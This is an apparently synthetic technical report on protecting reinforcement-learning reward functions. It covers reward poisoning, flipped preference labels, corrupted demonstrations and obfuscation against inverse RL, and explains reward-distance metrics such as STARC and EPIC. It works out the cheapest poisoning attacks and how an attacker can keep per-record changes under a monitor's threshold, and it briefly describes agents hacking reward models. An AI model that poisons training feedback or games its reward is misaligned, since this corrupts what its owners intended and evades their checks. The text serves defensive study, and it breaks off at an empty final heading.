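# Protecting a Reinforcement Learning Reward Function from Small, Non-Catastrophic Adversarial Trajectories

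## What a reward function is and how small trajectory changes threaten it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number as a reward for each action, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring in the highest total. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. Engineers use this method for robots, recommender systems, game-playing programs and the tuning of language models. Training uses no other description of the task, so altering the reward function changes what the agent learns to do, and working it out reveals what its owner cares about. Someone can alter it through small changes to the records of the agent's actions or rewards, or work it out just by watching the agent, without causing a visible accident.

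### A robot with one decision

Each morning, a delivery robot leaves a depot with a parcel and takes one of two routes. Route A is truly worth 1.0 to the robot's owner, and Route B is worth 0.8, perhaps because it takes longer. Being at the depot is the state, and taking A or B is the action. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as "depot, A" for this robot. For a language model, it is a prompt and the response to it. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. It can be fixed, such as "always take A", or involve chance, such as "take A with probability 0.75 and B otherwise".

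The return is the total reward that a policy collects. If the robot works indefinitely, the plain total grows without limit, so researchers usually discount it by multiplying each later reward by a further factor γ between 0 and 1. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) uses the standard notation, in which the value of a policy is the expected sum of γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) over all time steps t. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always takes A has a return of 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Always taking B gives 8, and the three-days-in-four policy gives 9.5.

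One more quantity matters throughout. The occupancy measure records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) explains occupancy as a discounted visiting frequency, and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. For the three-days-in-four policy, the occupancy is 0.75 on "depot, A" and 0.25 on "depot, B". Multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding the results gives 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95. Dividing by 1 − γ gives back the return of 9.5.

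The return is therefore the sum, over all roads, of each road's reward times how often the robot takes it. Someone can make a small change by tampering with the rewards or by changing how often the robot takes each road.

### Where the numbers come from

An engineer can write a reward function by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a simulated walking figure, a common test in research, that combines terms for staying upright and moving forward with a penalty for control effort. Handwritten rewards go wrong when the formula leaves out something that matters. The agent may then collect a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. If the delivery robot were rewarded for each scan of a parcel, it would get more reward from scanning the same parcel twice than from driving.

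The alternative is to learn the reward from people. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a program receives demonstrations and searches for a reward function that would explain them. One common version treats the probability of a trajectory as proportional to the exponential of its total reward, then picks the reward function under which the demonstrations are most likely. More than one reward function can explain the same demonstrations. If an expert driver always takes road A, that choice is optimal with rewards of 1.0 for A and 0.8 for the other road, with rewards of 5 and 1, or with equal rewards for both. Yu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason, and every IRL method adds some assumption to choose among the candidates.

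Comparisons take less work from people. A reviewer sees two trips and says which was better, and a reward model (a trained model that predicts reward) learns to give the preferred trip the higher score. Language models can now make these judgements too, or write the reward function themselves. *RDA* (2026), which proposes an agent for designing rewards, lists the drawbacks of learning them from data: the methods need curated datasets, and the resulting rewards are hard to correct once they go wrong. The dataset is the weak point for security because a learned reward depends on everyone whose trips or answers went into it, whereas a handwritten formula sits in one file that its owner can guard.

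### Keeping a reward correct, and keeping it secret

A survey by Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) sorts the literature by this difference. It classes attacks that push the agent into bad behaviour as threats to the reward function's security, and attempts to infer the function, with IRL as a tool of the attacker, as threats to its privacy. This report uses the terms integrity and secrecy instead. A reward function has integrity if the agent trains on the version its owner intended, and secrecy if an observer cannot work it out from the agent's behaviour.

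An outsider can attack integrity at four points, and the most direct is the reward signal. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many systems take their reward from users, in the form of clicks, purchases or the tone of a reply. In their example, a chatbot compliments a user, and the system records a positive reward if the user thanks it. A hostile user can reply angrily so that the system records a negative reward instead, without breaking into anything. This is called reward poisoning, and attackers usually use it to make the agent adopt a policy they have chosen.

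For the delivery robot, let the target policy be "always B". Whenever the robot takes A, the attacker subtracts 0.3 from the reward, so that A appears to be worth 0.7. B still earns its true reward of 0.8. A competent learner settles on B, and the owner's true return falls from 10 to 8, although the robot appears from its own records to be doing as well as possible. After that, the attacker has to interfere only on the rare trips by A, so nearly all the new records are true and an auditor who samples last week's log will probably find no tampering. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) builds its attack on the same feature, leaving the reward unchanged whenever the learner takes the target action at a state on the target policy's path.

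The attacker can also falsify demonstrations. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) studies a learner that receives trajectories from several experts, some of whom have secretly modified theirs to make the learner fail. That learner imitates the demonstrated actions directly, without first inferring a reward. But the same corrupted trips would mislead IRL, which would treat a driver's repeated choice of B as evidence that B is the better road.

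When a reward function is learned from comparisons, the adversary targets the labels. In the set-up of *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the adversary sees a person's true answer and decides whether to flip it before the learner receives it. The learner is given an upper limit on the number of flips, but it cannot ask the same question again to check an answer. If 55 of 100 reviewers prefer the trip by A, flipping six of their answers leaves 49 for A and 51 for B, so the data favour B.

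The last point of attack is the input that the reward model scores, with the training data and the model itself left unchanged. A model that scores trips from written logs may have learned to favor confident wording, so a confidently worded log of a trip by B could outscore a plain log of a trip by A. An outsider can write such a log. The agent can in effect do the same if training rewards it for finding the phrasing, and the attack then starts to overlap with the reward hacking that Yu and colleagues describe.

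Attackers also have other targets. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five: the environment, the agent's observations, its rewards, its actions and its policy. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) includes attacks that replace an action before it takes effect or change how the environment responds. For example, blocking route A with a traffic cone would also send the robot down route B, but it would not change the reward function.

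Keeping a reward function secret involves different parties. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes a user who defines a reward, an agent that learns a policy from it, and an observer who watches the agent and runs IRL on its behavior. In the paper's main example, rangers at a wildlife reserve patrol most where the valuable animals are, so a poacher who watches the patrols can learn where to hunt. The user, not the observer, changes the agent's behavior so that it points to the wrong reward.

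The delivery robot can do this with little loss of return. If it always takes A, an observer concludes that A is at least as good as B. If the owner sends it by B on three days in four, an observer who reads frequency as preference concludes that B is the favourite, and the owner's return drops to 8.5. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) describes a scheme of this type for a radar that faces a hostile target and deliberately responds suboptimally. The deception works only on an observer who takes the behaviour at face value. Chirra and colleagues note that standard IRL does so, but they also test their method against observers who know that someone is deceiving them.

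A reward function is harder to protect when the observer sees more. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) aims to mislead an observer who watches a single run and chooses among a known set of possible rewards. An IRL observer usually has many runs and starts from all possible rewards. One detour by B might fool the first observer, but to mislead someone who has logged the robot for a year, the owner has to change how often the robot takes each route.

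A loss of secrecy can also lead to a loss of integrity. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker knows the original reward function, and call this assumption standard in work on poisoning. An attacker who learns, for example through IRL, that the gap between the roads is 0.2 also knows how small a change will close it.

The same mathematics describes both harmful and legitimate changes to training data. Rakhsha and colleagues observe that poisoning is formally the same problem as machine teaching, in which a well-meaning teacher designs training material to bring a learner to a chosen policy. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that a teacher could use their framework to speed up learning. In IRL, both attackers and defenders may alter trajectories so that IRL returns the wrong reward. A malicious expert who doctors demonstrations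 is attacking the party running IRL, while an owner who disguises a robot's habits is defending against an intruder who runs IRL on them. Any result such as "IRL fails when a tenth of the trajectories change" therefore needs a statement of who changed the trajectories, because the failure harms the defender in the first case and protects the defender in the second.

### What "minimal" measures

A minimal change is as small as possible under some measure of size. Researchers use several measures, and which of two attacks is smaller can depend on the measure.

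Zhang and colleagues limit the change at each step, so the attacker can raise or lower a reward by no more than a fixed amount. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues add up the absolute changes over all of training, and consider an attack small if that total grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Rakhsha and colleagues consider the largest single change the natural measure of an attack's size when the attacker alters the environment once, before the agent plans, but prefer the sum of the changes when the attacker interferes while the agent is learning.

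Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips and, after some early exploring, has taken A 50 times and B 950 times. If the attacker subtracts 0.3 from the reward for each trip by A, the largest single change is 0.3 and the total change is 15. If a monitor flags any single change above 0.11, the attacker can still give B the higher reward by lowering A's to 0.89 and raising B's to 0.91, but must now alter every trip. The total change is then 110 if the robot divides its trips the same way. The second attack is about a third the size of the first by largest single change but more than seven times its size by total change, so a monitor tuned to one attack could miss the other.

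Other studies count how many records an attack changes, regardless of how much each one changes. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lets the adversary change rewards and transitions arbitrarily, but only in a limited fraction of episodes. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) counts time steps, and at each step the attacker has a fixed probability of replacing the reward. For comparisons, the natural unit is the flipped label. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) lists the fraction of corrupted samples and the cumulative sum of corruptions as the constraints used in earlier studies. Under a count of changed records, the first attack on the robot affects 5 per cent of trips and the second affects all of them.

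Finally, one can measure the statistical distance between altered and normal behaviour. If the robot normally takes A every day and switches to B one day in ten, its occupancy changes from 1 for A and 0 for B to 0.9 and 0.1, a shift of 0.1 in probability. Dasgupta compares suspect trajectories with clean ones using an occupancy measure and the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two paths are when both are followed in order. He also records the fraction of trajectories altered and the fraction of each one altered, which only the adversary knows. Distance alone can mislead, because a trajectory close to the clean ones may contain a few wrong moves at the states where they do most harm, and an honest expert who has found a better way to do the task may look like an outlier.

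*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) shows how an owner can mask a utility function from an adversary's IRL while keeping the altered responses as close as possible to the originals, because deviating from them reduces performance. The attacker in Rakhsha and colleagues wants a small change for a different reason, to escape detection.

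### What "non-catastrophic" rules out

The phrase "minimal and non-catastrophic" comes from *Protecting Reward Function of Reinforcement Learning via Minimal and Non-catastrophic Adversarial Trajectory* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2021). In that paper, the owner of a commercially valuable reward function alters the agent's own trajectories so that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) recovers the wrong function. Both conditions are meant to preserve the agent's normal performance. The defender therefore makes the adversarial changes, which is easy to misread from the title.

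A non-catastrophic trajectory is one that avoids every state on a list of unacceptable states, which someone must write beforehand. For the delivery robot, the list might contain a collision and a lost parcel. Neither route leads to a collision or a lost parcel, so the robot's trajectory is still non-catastrophic when an attacker pushes it onto route B. But its owner loses 0.2 a day, or 73 a year without discounting, and the loss won't appear in any incident report.

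An attacker avoids the outcomes on the list to stay hidden, since a collision brings an investigation, and investigators may find the altered rewards. An owner who is disguising the robot's habits avoids them for safety, because the robot could damage real parcels or hurt real pedestrians. The same line of code can enforce the constraint in both cases, but an attacker who no longer needs to hide has no reason to respect it.

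Small inputs can have harmful outcomes. Zhang and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks soon after its release. Each message was a single piece of user feedback, but the resulting change in Tay's behavior was obvious.

Another safeguard is a floor on average performance. Chirra and colleagues guarantee a minimum expected reward while the agent deceives its observer, which limits how much reward the agent can give up for secrecy. With a floor of 0.85 a day, the robot may take B on up to three days in four. The same floor would also allow a robot that earns 1.0 on 99 trips and −5 on the hundredth because it crashes, since its average is still 0.94. An owner who wants to exclude crashes has to prohibit them explicitly.

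| What is altered | By whom | What is lost | Kind of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards recorded during training | Outsider | Integrity: the agent learns the attacker's target policy | Check how large a change the task can withstand; train with methods that tolerate some false rewards |
| Demonstrations | Malicious or careless expert | Integrity: IRL infers the wrong reward | Compare with trusted demonstrations; discard or down-weight suspect parts |
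| Comparison labels | Outsider or dishonest reviewer | Integrity: the reward model prefers the wrong behaviour | Learning methods that allow for a limited number of false labels |
| Outputs that a reward model scores | Outsider, or the agent during training | Integrity: poor work earns a high score | Train the reward model on misleading outputs |
| Nothing; an observer records the agent's behaviour | No one, until the owner responds | Secrecy: the observer recovers the reward | The owner alters the agent's behaviour, within limits on cost and danger |

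## Measuring whether a reward function has been changed or copied

An owner who suspects tampering can compare the intended reward function with the one the agent is training on. An owner who wants to keep the function secret can run IRL on the agent's behaviour before an outsider does, then compare the result with the true function. In both cases, simply subtracting one function from the other can miss a serious change or exaggerate a harmless one.

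### Why subtraction misleads

The delivery robot's rewards for routes A and B are (1.0, 0.8). An attacker changes them to (0.85, 0.95), so the robot now takes route B. The usual measure of the gap between two lists of numbers is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Both rewards moved by 0.15, so the distance is about 0.21. If an engineer instead multiplies both original rewards by ten, the pair becomes (10, 8) and the distance is about 11.5, but the robot still takes route A. Any alarm threshold between those two distances would miss the attack and flag the engineer's change.

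These errors can be arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that multiplying a reward function by a large enough positive constant can move it any Euclidean distance from the original without changing any decision. Conversely, a reward function scaled down almost to zero is very close to its own negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

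Subtracting one reward function from another is also a poor way to measure whether a reward function has been kept secret. Some privacy methods add random noise to the agent's computations and guarantee that reward functions that are close together lead to the same policy, so an observer cannot tell which one is real. Chirra and colleagues object that "close" here means numerically close. An observer who cannot tell whether the rewards for routes A and B are (1.0, 0.8) or (1.05, 0.75) still knows that A is the better route.

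An observer cannot recover the exact reward values, because IRL can at best narrow the true function down to a set of candidates. Skalse (2025) calls this limit partial identifiability in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A useful measure of copying therefore has to ignore differences that no behaviour could reveal.

### Changes that leave the ordering of policies intact

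The ordering of policies ranks every possible policy, including those the agent will never use, by the return it would collect. Skalse and Abate, relying on their earlier proof, state that two reward functions produce the same ordering in a given environment exactly when some combination of positive scaling, redistribution over next states and potential shaping turns one into the other.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, as the engineer did.

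Redistribution over next states changes the reward for each outcome of an action but keeps the action's average reward fixed. Suppose the road on route B is clear four days in five. The owner can give the robot a reward of 0.8 for every trip by B, or 1.0 on clear days and 0 on blocked ones. Both schemes average 0.8, so switching between them gives the robot no new reason to choose or avoid B.

Potential shaping moves reward from one point in a trajectory to another. It assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and changes the reward for going from state s to the next state s′ as follows:

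R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose route B takes two steps, passing through a checkpoint with a potential of 1, and every other state has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, potential shaping gives the robot an extra 0.9 for reaching the checkpoint and takes away 1.0 for leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.9 and it cancels the gain. Adding the same constant to every reward is also potential shaping, with the same potential in every state.

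Two of these changes are harmless only under particular conditions. If the robot discounted at 0.8, the checkpoint bonus would favor route B by 0.1. If the road were clear only half the time, the second reward scheme would make B worth 0.5. A claim that two reward functions are equivalent therefore needs a stated discount factor and environment.

### The STARC distance

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) turned this result into a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC. Skalse and Abate use one of these distances to study how sensitive IRL is to small perturbations of behaviour. Calculating a STARC distance takes three steps.

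1. Remove the irrelevant part. Of all the functions that shaping and redistribution can produce from the original, take the one with the smallest Euclidean length, written c(R). The robot has one state and always returns to it, so only a constant can be removed. Subtracting the average of 0.9 turns (1.0, 0.8) into (0.1, −0.1).
2. Normalise. Divide by the length, here about 0.14, to get (0.71, −0.71). This removes any difference of scale.
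3. Compare. Take the Euclidean distance between the two results and halve it, so that the answer lies between 0 and 1.

In symbols, where neither function reduces to zero in the first step:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖

The attacker's pair (0.85, 0.95) becomes (−0.05, 0.05) and then (−0.71, 0.71), which is a distance of 2 from the original, or 1 after halving. The engineer's pair (10, 8) becomes (1, −1) and then (0.71, −0.71), so its distance from the original is 0.

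A distance of 0 means that two reward functions order policies the same way, and 1 means that they order them in reverse. A constant reward, under which every policy is equally good, is 0.5 from any reward that distinguishes between policies. Skalse and Abate also give roughly 0.5 for two unrelated reward functions, but their formula gives about 0.71 for functions at right angles. A pseudometric is a distance measure that can be zero between two different objects. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes this property as ideal for comparing rewards, since equivalent functions can contain different numbers.

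The main argument for STARC is a guarantee about regret, the true return that an agent loses by following one policy instead of a better one. Let J₁(π) be the return of policy π under the true reward R₁. If the other reward R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant that does not depend on the two rewards. A small distance therefore limits the damage from switching policies on the advice of R₂. Skalse and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction: for any two rewards there is some switch of policies that R₂ would endorse and that costs at least a fixed multiple of the distance. They conclude that any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

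The formula divides the loss by the gap between the best and worst returns, which for the robot is 10 − 8 = 2. The attack reduces the return by the full 2, so the distance is 1, the maximum, even though the owner still gets 80 per cent of the best return. An owner who wants to know the loss in money needs a different measure.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 measures tracked regret, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a standard version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC, an older measure described below. In large environments, the exact distance is infeasible to calculate and has to be estimated from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was about 0.9, on a scale running to 2, when the true distance was 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward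 and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, so the ranking was right even though the values were not. An owner using sampled distances should first measure a harmless copy of the intended reward to learn what estimate to expect when nothing important has changed.

### EPIC and the objections to it

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which Skalse and Abate describe as the most widely used measure of this kind. It first removes potential shaping by adding averages to each reward:

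C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters inside the brackets stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the user chooses. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term and raises the average by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. It ranges from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the rewards' scale. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). For the delivery robot, the distances are the same as under STARC, 1 for the attack and 0 for the multiplication by ten.

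Skalse and Abate object that EPIC does not remove redistribution over next states. The two ways of rewarding route B, a flat 0.8 or 1.0 on clear days only, are equivalent for every decision but have an EPIC distance above zero. Skalse and Abate prove that redistribution alone can produce pairs of equivalent rewards with an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1. An owner checking integrity would get a false alarm. The problem is worse for an owner checking secrecy, since the observer may hold a perfect working copy that EPIC places far from the original. Skalse and Abate also note that EPIC lacks STARC's two guarantees. Gleave and colleagues did prove an upper bound on regret, but it scales with the size of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues reply that the rewards can be huge even when the best and worst policies are almost equally good.

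An advantage of EPIC is that it needs no knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. Gleave and colleagues designed it this way so that the comparison would still hold when the agent moves somewhere new. In one of their examples, two rewards for a small grid have the same best policy if every move succeeds, but different best policies if the agent sometimes slips towards a cliff. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. Redistribution is harmless only while the odds of each outcome stay the same, so an owner about to send the robot to another city may want to know about differences that would matter there.

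However, EPIC's independence from the environment makes it less reliable for learned rewards. Its averages include impossible transitions, such as a jump from the depot to a customer's door. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a reward model gives inaccurate values for cases outside its training data, and proposes a variant, DARD, that accounts for the environment's dynamics. Skalse and colleagues found that impossible transitions can still affect DARD, and nobody had proved a regret bound for it.

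Experiments with EPIC have given mixed results. Gleave and colleagues trained agents in a maze on several learned rewards. Two rewards with distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one produced agents with returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. Two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, led to returns of −27 and −31. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which studies methods that revise a reward over repeated rounds, found almost no relation between EPIC distance and benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another. These results are compatible because a small distance limits how much return an agent loses, but a reward far from the reference can still train a capable agent. A large EPIC distance is therefore a reason to investigate, but by itself it is weak evidence of damage.

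### Expected value difference and the rollout test

Expected value difference measures the damage directly. It is the true return lost by acting on the inferred reward:

EVD = J(π*) − J(π̂)

Here J is the return under the true reward, π* is the best policy for that reward, and π̂ is the policy obtained from the inferred reward. *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits the measure to a 2011 paper by Levine and colleagues. For the robot, the expected value difference is 10 − 8 = 2 for the attack and 0 for the multiplication by ten. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a similar measure, inverse learning error, which compares the values of the two policies across states.

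In practice, the owner usually has to train an agent on the inferred reward and measure how much reward it earns under the true one. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. It takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may only mean that training failed. The agent also has to be new. In the maze experiment, one IRL method produced a reward function and trained a policy alongside it. That policy earned −5.4, but a new agent trained on the same reward earned −27, because the reward was adequate only along the paths the first policy took.

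A good result can also mislead. Suppose the robot has a third route, C, and the true rewards for A, B and C are (1.0, 0.8, 0.2), but IRL infers (1.0, 0.2, 0.8). The best route is still A, so the rollout test shows no loss. Yet the two sets of rewards are almost uncorrelated (Pearson correlation −0.04), and their STARC distance is 0.72. If roadworks then close route A, a robot using the inferred reward will choose C and collect a return of 2 instead of the 8 available from route B. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) guards against this by also measuring expected value difference in a new world without demonstrations.

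The best route can also change when the distance and the loss are both tiny, as when the true rewards are (1.0, 0.98, 0) and the inferred rewards are (0.98, 1.0, 0).

| True rewards | Altered or inferred rewards | Euclidean distance | STARC distance | Expected value difference | What is preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.8) | (0.85, 0.95) | 0.21 | 1 | 2 | Neither the ordering nor the best route |
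| (1.0, 0.8) | (10, 8) | 11.5 | 0 | 0 | The whole ordering |
| (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) | (1.0, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0 | The best route only |
| (1.0, 0.98, 0) | (0.98, 1.0, 0) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.2 | Neither the ordering nor the best route |

When training an agent is impractical, an owner can compare how two rewards rank recorded trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses this method because its environments have long tasks and continuous states. The ranking also covers poor trajectories as well as the best ones, which is another reason the paper uses it. In the example with routes B and C swapped, the two rewards rank two of the three pairs of routes the same way.

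### Checking integrity

To protect integrity, an owner wants the distance between the current reward function and the intended one to be small. STARC is a suitable measure if the owner has the intended function and can sample from the environment where the agent will work. EPIC is a reasonable second choice if that environment is likely to change. Expected value difference then measures how much return the agent loses because of any detected change. Yu and colleagues recommend distances for checks on stored data because computing them doesn't require training a policy, but only when that data contains the true rewards.

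An owner who learned the reward from people has no true reward function to compare it with. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a trusted substitute, for instance from a large, carefully collected dataset. Distances of this kind obey the triangle inequality, so the owner can use the substitute to bound the live model's distance from the intended reward. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the intended reward and the live model is 0.30 from the substitute, the live model is between 0.25 and 0.35 from the intended reward.

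The measured distance between two rewards depends on which transitions are compared as well as on the formula. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true one everywhere except near one remote spot in the maze, where it gives more reward than the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on transitions from an expert agent and 0.017 on transitions from an agent moving at random. The distance rose to 0.397 only on transitions from a mixture of the two, which sometimes got around the wall and then wandered off. An agent trained on Mirage received a return of −30. An attacker could plant such a change, and an audit that used only ordinary trajectories would miss it.

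### Checking secrecy

Someone keeping a reward function secret wants the reward an observer recovers to be far from the true one. Chirra and colleagues divide recovered rewards into three grades. The best copies rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. Weaker copies have the same optimal policies but rank the rest differently, and the weakest have different optimal policies.

An observer learns the most from the full ordering of policies, because policies can mix actions. With true rewards of (1.0, 0.8, 0.2), a robot that takes A on three days in four and C on the fourth earns 0.8 a day on average, the same as one that always takes B. The ordering includes this tie, so the observer can work out that B's reward lies three-quarters of the way from C's to A's. Only the scale and zero point of the rewards remain hidden. In the wildlife reserve, a poacher whose copied reward gives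 the same optimal policy learns how the rangers would ideally patrol. If the copy also gives the full ordering, the poacher learns how the other areas compare, and so where to go when the best one is guarded.

A STARC distance of 0 corresponds to the best grade of copy. Expected value difference is 0 for both that grade and the next one down, so a secrecy check that relies on the rollout test alone cannot tell the worst leak from the second worst. The grades are also all or nothing, so the observer's copy in the last row of the table gets the lowest grade even though it reveals almost everything, which only the STARC distance of 0.02 shows.

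Chirra and colleagues report the rollout test, Pearson correlation and EPIC side by side. Unrelated rewards have an EPIC distance of about 0.7. In a grid of four connected rooms, one version of their deception method left the observer with a correlation of 0.03 and an EPIC distance of 0.69, meaning the observer learned almost nothing about the reward. In randomly generated environments, another version left a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.39.

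The safest distance depends on whether the observer suspects deception. At the maximum distance of 1, the observer's ordering is the exact reverse of the true one. This misleads a trusting observer as much as possible, but a suspicious observer can reverse the sign and recover the true ordering. A distance near 0.7 hides more from a suspicious observer.

All these figures also depend on the observer that the owner simulates. A simulated observer with ten trajectories may recover little of the reward function even when a real observer with a year of logs would recover a lot. Chirra and colleagues therefore also test against an observer who knows the agent's exact occupancy measure, which is the most anyone could learn by watching the agent.

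## Checking whether small reward changes can redirect an agent

A distance between two rewards measures a change that someone has already made, but an owner can also estimate before any attack how large a change an attacker would need. The owner picks a harmful target policy and finds the smallest change that would make the agent adopt it. The size of that change depends heavily on whether the attacker edits a finished log or interferes while the agent is learning.

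### The cheapest edit to a stored log

Some agents learn from a fixed log of past behaviour, which an attacker can edit before training starts. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, wrote down the attacker's problem for this case. Their attacker has the whole log, knows how the learner works, and may rewrite any recorded reward but not the recorded states and actions. The learner averages the recorded rewards for each action in each state, estimates from the same log where each action leads, and then plans the best policy. The attacker solves:

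minimise ‖r − r⁰‖

subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every action a other than π†(s)

Here r⁰ is the list of true rewards in the log, r is the altered list, and the bars stand for whichever measure of size the attacker prefers. The target policy takes action π†(s) in state s. Q(s, a) is the return the learner expects if it takes action a in state s and follows the target policy from then on:

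Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′))

R̂ is the average of the altered rewards, and P̂ is how often the action led to each next state in the log.

The margin ε ensures that a smallest reward change exists. If the target action only had to be better by any amount above zero, the attacker could always make the change slightly smaller. A fixed margin also rules out ties. The constraints are all linear, so a standard solver finds the true minimum.

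For the delivery robot, let the target be "always B" with a margin of 0.1. Both routes bring the robot back to the same depot, so everything after the first trip cancels and B's reward must exceed A's by at least 0.1. B starts 0.2 behind, so the attacker has to shift the difference by 0.3. If the log holds one trip by each route, the smallest Euclidean change lowers A's reward by 0.15 and raises B's by 0.15. The rewards go from (1.0, 0.8) to (0.85, 0.95), the altered pair that had the maximum STARC distance. B leads by exactly 0.1 because a larger lead would require a larger change.

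With an uneven log, the measure of size decides where the changes go. For 50 trips by A and 950 by B, the solutions are:

| What the attacker minimises | Change to each A record | Change to each B record | Records altered | Size of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | −0.30 | 0 | 50 | 15 |
| Euclidean length | −0.285 | +0.015 | 1,000 | 2.07 |
| Largest single change | −0.15 | +0.15 | 1,000 | 0.15 |

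An owner can estimate how much an attacker must change the rewards without computing the attack itself. Let G be the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action falls short of the best alternative in the clean log, plus the margin. For the robot, G is 0.3. Ma and colleagues prove that if the attacker keeps the largest change to any single reward as small as possible, that change lies between ½(1 − γ)G and ½(1 + γ)G. With γ = 0.9, the bounds are 0.015 and 0.285, and the actual value is 0.15. If the attacker minimises the total change instead, the upper bound is multiplied by the number of records, and the lower bound by the number of records for the rarest action. Collecting more data therefore raises the total change an attacker must make, but it does not protect against an attacker who can shift every record slightly.

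The same paper proves that this attack can teach a learner any target policy if the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, and the log contains every action in every state at least once. The paper also attacks a standard engineering controller, which assumes that the system responds linearly and that costs are quadratic. The attacker can teach this controller only linear rules that are optimal for some quadratic cost, so the assumptions built into a learner can rule out some target policies.

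The same question applies to comparison labels, except that the attacker flips answers instead of changing reward values. An owner who suspects that a log has been edited can choose a policy that performs tolerably with or without the edit, but this is a separate task from working out how easy the edit would be.

### Interfering while the agent learns

*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) bounds how much an attacker must alter the environment, either before planning or during live training. It concludes that an attacker can teach any target policy under mild conditions.

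During live training, a different attack needs the smallest total change to the rewards, because the learner's own behaviour determines which rewards come up. The even split, (0.85, 0.95), changes the reward by 0.15 on every trip, which adds up to 1,500 over 10,000 trips. The earlier attack, which leaves B alone and reports A as 0.7, changes the reward by 0.3 only when the robot tries A. If the robot tries A 100 times in those 10,000 trips, the total change is 30.

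The attacker needs to change rewards less per trip as the number of trips grows. If the number of tries of A rises with the square root of the number of trips, a million trips include 1,000 tries of A, and the attacker changes rewards by a total of 300. That is ten times the earlier total for a hundred times as many trips.

But the attack that alters only one route needs larger changes to individual rewards than one that alters both. If the owner rejects any reported reward more than 0.15 away from its usual value, the robot is still vulnerable, but the attacker has to alter the trips by B as well. So a cap that is too loose to prevent an attack can still make it much easier to notice.

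### How large each change must be

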